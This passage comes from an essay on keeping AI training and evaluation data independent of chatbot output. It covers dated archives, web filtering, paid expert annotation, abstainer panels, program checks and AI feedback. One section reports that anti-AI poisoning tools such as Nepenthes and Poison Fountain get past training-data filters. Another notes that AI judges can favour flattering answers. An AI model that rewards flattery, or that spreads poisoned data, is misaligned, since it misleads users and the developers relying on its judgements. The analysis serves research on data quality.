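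Keeping later text out was difficult even with a cutoff almost a century ago. Talkie picked up some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although its developers had trained a classifier to remove anachronistic documents. Levine and colleagues blame faulty dates and later additions to old books, such as introductions and footnotes. Training a modern model further on old books would not help. As *Lüshi-1840* (2026) notes of one such attempt, the model has no real cutoff because it keeps what it learned before.

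A cutoff of 2022 is much less severe, and some developers have trained models with a separate cutoff for every year from 1999 to 2024. But research cited in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) found that language models do worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger doesn't fix this. These models' values are dated too. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie can offend users because it reflects the culture of its sources. A 2022 archive would seem less foreign, but it contains no public debate about anything that has happened since.

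This also limits archives as reference data. If the human text in every round of Hardt's calculation came from the same archive, it would pull the model back towards what people wrote in 2022.

Archives are therefore most useful for subjects that change slowly and for checking other data. Visokay and colleagues used web crawls from before ChatGPT's release to estimate how often a detector raises false alarms. Similarly, a developer can use saved preference data to test whether a new reward model still predicts choices that people made in 2022.

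### Cleaning recent web text

Developers need recent text to cover later events, and most of what they have published about preparing it concerns quality. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes starting with 104 Common Crawl snapshots from mid-2013 to late 2024. Simple rules removed 76% of the documents, and a filter for English removed another 2.5%. More than nine of those eleven years came before ChatGPT, so the choice of snapshots probably limited AI text more than these rules did.

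*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pool of 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and commercial suppliers. The developers sorted the pages by subject before filtering them, partly to keep technical material that general rules might discard. They then used classifiers to rate the quality of web text, science and code.

Filters like these remove gibberish well but often miss plausible errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use to feed bad data to crawlers. One of them, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages. When the researchers rebuilt the filters behind FineWeb, a popular training collection, 3% of the archived maze pages got through. Of 36 such pages captured in two crawls, one appeared in the published collection. Another tool, Poison Fountain, supplies faulty code. The filters from the code model StarCoder2 let 93.6% of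 it through, although an audit found defects in about two-thirds of the code it examined. The researchers conclude that developers must check whether content is correct or where it came from.

Chatbot text is more like the faulty code than the maze, because it reads fluently even when it is wrong. A classifier that rewards tidy prose might even favour it over a person's rambling forum post.

Filtering for legal reasons can also remove pages worth keeping. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a filter, meant to help a model comply with the EU's AI Act, that excludes news sites, publishers, ebook collections and academic journals to avoid copyright claims. Excluding these sites, which contain a lot of edited human writing, may be necessary, but it raises the share of everything else, including the small business sites where AI text is most common.

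The largest companies publish less detail. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It says it cleaned the data with methods including deduplication and classification. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's public summaries, finds that they generally describe training data only at a high level. People outside the company can't tell from such descriptions how much of the data is synthetic.

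### Paying for new human writing and judgements

Developers can also commission new data and control how people produce it. This mostly protects the tests and the later stages of training. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on the people who do this work, describes hundreds of contractors at the data company Mercor who spent hours on each task. They wrote a question that a user might ask, an ideal answer, and then a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal.

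Expert work is expensive. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report, gives average pay at Mercor as $111 an hour, compared with $31 for the average AI trainer. Doctors can earn up to $250 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered civil rights lawyers $400 an hour. Mercor's chief executive says AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, though he has a business interest in saying so.

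The market for contractors is large, but the amount of text they could write is tiny by the standards of pretraining. Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which relays a report by The Information. At $111 an hour, the contractors' share would buy about 3.7 million hours of work. If they spent all those hours writing 500 words an hour, they would produce about 1.8 billion words, or roughly 2.5 billion tokens, a hundredth of the Harvard book collection. Commissioning a trillion tokens would cost about $170 billion at that rate, and almost $50 billion at $31 an hour.

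Collecting independent human judgements for testing costs far less than commissioning the text to pretrain a model, which even a large developer could not come close to affording. A thousand judgements that take five minutes each add up to 83 hours, or about $9,000 at the expert rate. Even if supervision doubled that price, a large developer could easily afford a fresh independent test for every new model.

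These prices don't show that the data is independent. Developers pay for expertise, and a lawyer paid $400 an hour may use a chatbot every day in her ordinary work. Working conditions can also encourage contractors to copy from chatbots. A contractor interviewed for Bianet's *Humans in the machine* said her client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Mercor has contractors install monitoring software, but software on a laptop can't detect a chatbot used on a phone.

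Supervised annotation would prevent people from copying AI output during a session. They would work in a room without their own devices, as in a professional exam, on computers that can't reach a chatbot. The experiment by Schroeder's team suggests how much this could matter, since annotators who never saw GPT-4's tags chose about half as many of them as annotators who did. But supervision can't remove a taste or a stock argument that an annotator picked up from chatbots at home, and it makes recruitment slower and less varied because people have to travel.

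Provenance records can help with writing that people do elsewhere. A writer keeps dated drafts and declares which tools she used, and the buyer stores both with the text. An archive can also publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so that any change to the file changes the code. Years later, a matching fingerprint proves that the text existed when the archive published the fingerprint, but not that a person wrote it.

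Developers get some human data from their own users almost for free. Zvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.5* that the model's training data included data from users who opted in. Burden and colleagues see access to users as another advantage for established companies, which can ask millions of people which of two answers they prefer. But those people chose the product and have been reading its answers, so their data is some of the least independent human data a developer could collect.

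### Judges with little exposure to AI

A limited-exposure panel consists of judges who rarely or never use chatbots. It protects preference data and tests from the tastes people pick up from using chatbots, which supervision can't remove. The main difficulty is finding the judges, because people who avoid AI are rare. They are also unusual in other ways. At the 2% rate that Kirk's team found in 2025, a developer would have to screen almost 50,000 people to recruit 1,000.

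A developer could instead pay a random half of an ordinary panel to avoid chatbots for several months. The two halves would start out alike, so a difference in their later judgments would show the effect of recent use. Some people would cheat, and nobody knows how long a learned preference takes to fade, or whether it fades completely.

The panel can be small if the developer uses it to correct the results of a larger one. Suppose 10,000 ordinary judges and 400 abstainers each compare one pair of answers from the same set, produced by an older model. The ordinary judges choose the flattering answer 62% of the time, and the abstainers choose it 50% of the time. Later, the ordinary judges choose a new model's flattering answers 58% of the time. The developer subtracts the 12-point gap and estimates that abstainers would have chosen them 46% of the time. Sampling error from the 400 abstainers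 alone gives this estimate a margin of error of about 5 points, and the method assumes that the gap is the same for both models.

No published comparison seems to show that such a panel gives better verdicts than ordinary judges. It might give worse ones on some questions, for instance if regular chatbot users have learned to spot invented facts.

### Checks that don't depend on opinion

A computer can run a program that a model writes, and a checking program can test every step of a proof the model writes in a formal language. The results don't depend on anyone's taste, so c is zero for the check itself, even if every programmer now writes like a chatbot. 凤凰网 reports that this made software engineering an exception when chatbots sounded clever but were too unreliable to be much use. A model could learn by trial and error whether its code compiled and printed the right words.

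Such checks can replace the reward model in training and the human grader in testing, but people still decide what to check. Suppose a programmer wants customers sorted by surname, but her tests contain only English names. A program that mishandles Spanish double surnames will pass. If she has the same model write both the program and the tests, it may well make the same oversight in both. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows as stated, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant.

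Experiments and real outcomes can provide an independent check in other subjects, but more slowly. A chemist can make the compound that a model proposed, and a forecast turns out right or wrong. Advice is harder to check. Suppose half of the people who ask a chatbot about their debts are debt-free three years later, and a better chatbot would raise that to 51%. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 40,000 people in each of two randomly assigned groups, and the developer has to wait three years. Outcomes that arrive quickly, such as clicks or time spent, are often ones the model itself influences.

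Some claims in an essay on whether to ban cars from city centres can be checked against measurements. For example, data from cities that have tried bans can show whether they make the air cleaner. But measurements can't settle how much cleaner air should count against a disabled driver's access to the shops, and whether the essay is well written depends partly on how it strikes its readers. For style, ethics and much personal advice, the developer is trying to measure people's judgement itself, so there is nothing further to check that judgement against.

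AI companies have tried to address this problem by turning judgement into checklists. According to 凤凰网, no objective test shows whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so the companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write strict criteria. Written criteria help because other experts can read and dispute them, but they still record opinions. If the professionals have learned from chatbots that a good essay gives both sides equal space, every model that developers grade against their checklist will learn it too.

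### The case for needing less human data

Developers may not need much fresh human data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on checked synthetic data did much better than those trained on unchecked synthetic data and, in some settings, better than those trained on the full human-written dataset. These results don't contradict the research on model collapse, because checking adds information that the generating model lacked.

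How much a model can improve through checking and retraining depends on the checker. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that, in linear regression, whether a round helps depends on the checker's bias, how strictly it filters, and how much synthetic data there is. To see why bias matters, suppose the right answer is 0, a model's answers centre on 5, and the checker wrongly favours answers near 1. If each round moves the model's answers halfway to 1, they go from 5 to 3, then to 2, then to 1.5. The model improves a lot in three rounds, but it will settle at 1 and never reach 0. A better model that started at 0.5 would get worse, because it would also move towards 1.

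When a compiler or a proof checker checks a model's work, the bias can be close to zero, and developers may be able to keep improving models for a long time with few new human examples. An AI judge that favors flattering answers, however, would pass that bias on to every model it checked.

The other substitute for human data is AI feedback guided by written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares pairs of answers against a list of principles, and its choices replace those of annotators. Anthropic says that the later training of Claude Opus 4.7 aimed to align its behaviour with the values in a document called Claude's constitution. AI feedback is far cheaper than human labels. Written principles also stay the same until someone changes them, whereas annotators' tastes can drift unnoticed, and the public can read the principles and object to them.

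But a model has to interpret the principle, and in doing so it can pass on the style of its own era, as happened with talkie. Levine and colleagues trained talkie on old text, then fine-tuned it on examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides so that it wouldn't learn a modern chatbot's manner. They then trained it further, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring how well it followed instructions. Talkie's average score rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but a smaller version came out of this training speaking in listicles, even though Claude was only supposed to rate how well it followed instructions.

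Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by taking TypewriterLM's example answers from documents written before 1913 and rejecting any answer with words that weren't in its source passage, apart from common function words. Even so, Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and an AI judge helped choose which examples to keep.

A program test gets its authority from what the computer does when it runs the program, whereas a principle such as "be fair to both sides" depends on the people who wrote it and those who accept it. If they drafted it with a chatbot, or if years of reading chatbot output have shaped their idea of fairness, the principle is no more independent than an annotator's rating. Even if the principle is independent, the AI judge applying it may have learned from AI-written essays that fairness means giving each side equal space. To find out, the developer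 has to compare the judge's verdicts with those of people it hasn't influenced.

That comparison takes perhaps a few thousand human verdicts instead of millions. AI feedback can therefore greatly reduce how much human data developers need, but it also makes the independence of the remaining data much more important.

| Measure | Scarcity | Contamination | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives from before late 2022 | Adds old text, such as scanned books, but nothing new | Strong protection if the dates are reliable | Strong protection, but only for what people knew and valued then |
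| Filtering recent web text | Makes it worse | Removes much pure AI text and little edited text | No effect |
| Commissioned and supervised work | Affordable for tests and examples, far too expensive for pretraining | Strong protection under supervision, uncertain without it | Prevents copying but not learned habits |
| Provenance records | No effect | Help with new text if writers are honest | Little effect |
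| Limited-exposure panels | No effect | Little effect without supervision | Partial protection, untested so far |
| Program tests, proofs and real outcomes | Reduce the need for human data, mostly in mathematics and code | Make deliberate synthetic data safer | Expose errors that people and models share, where there is a result to check |
| Synthetic data checked by an AI judge | Supplies as much text as developers want | Developers know which data is synthetic | No better than the judge |
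| AI feedback on written principles | Replaces most human labels | Developers know which labels are synthetic | Depends on who wrote the principles and how the judge reads them |
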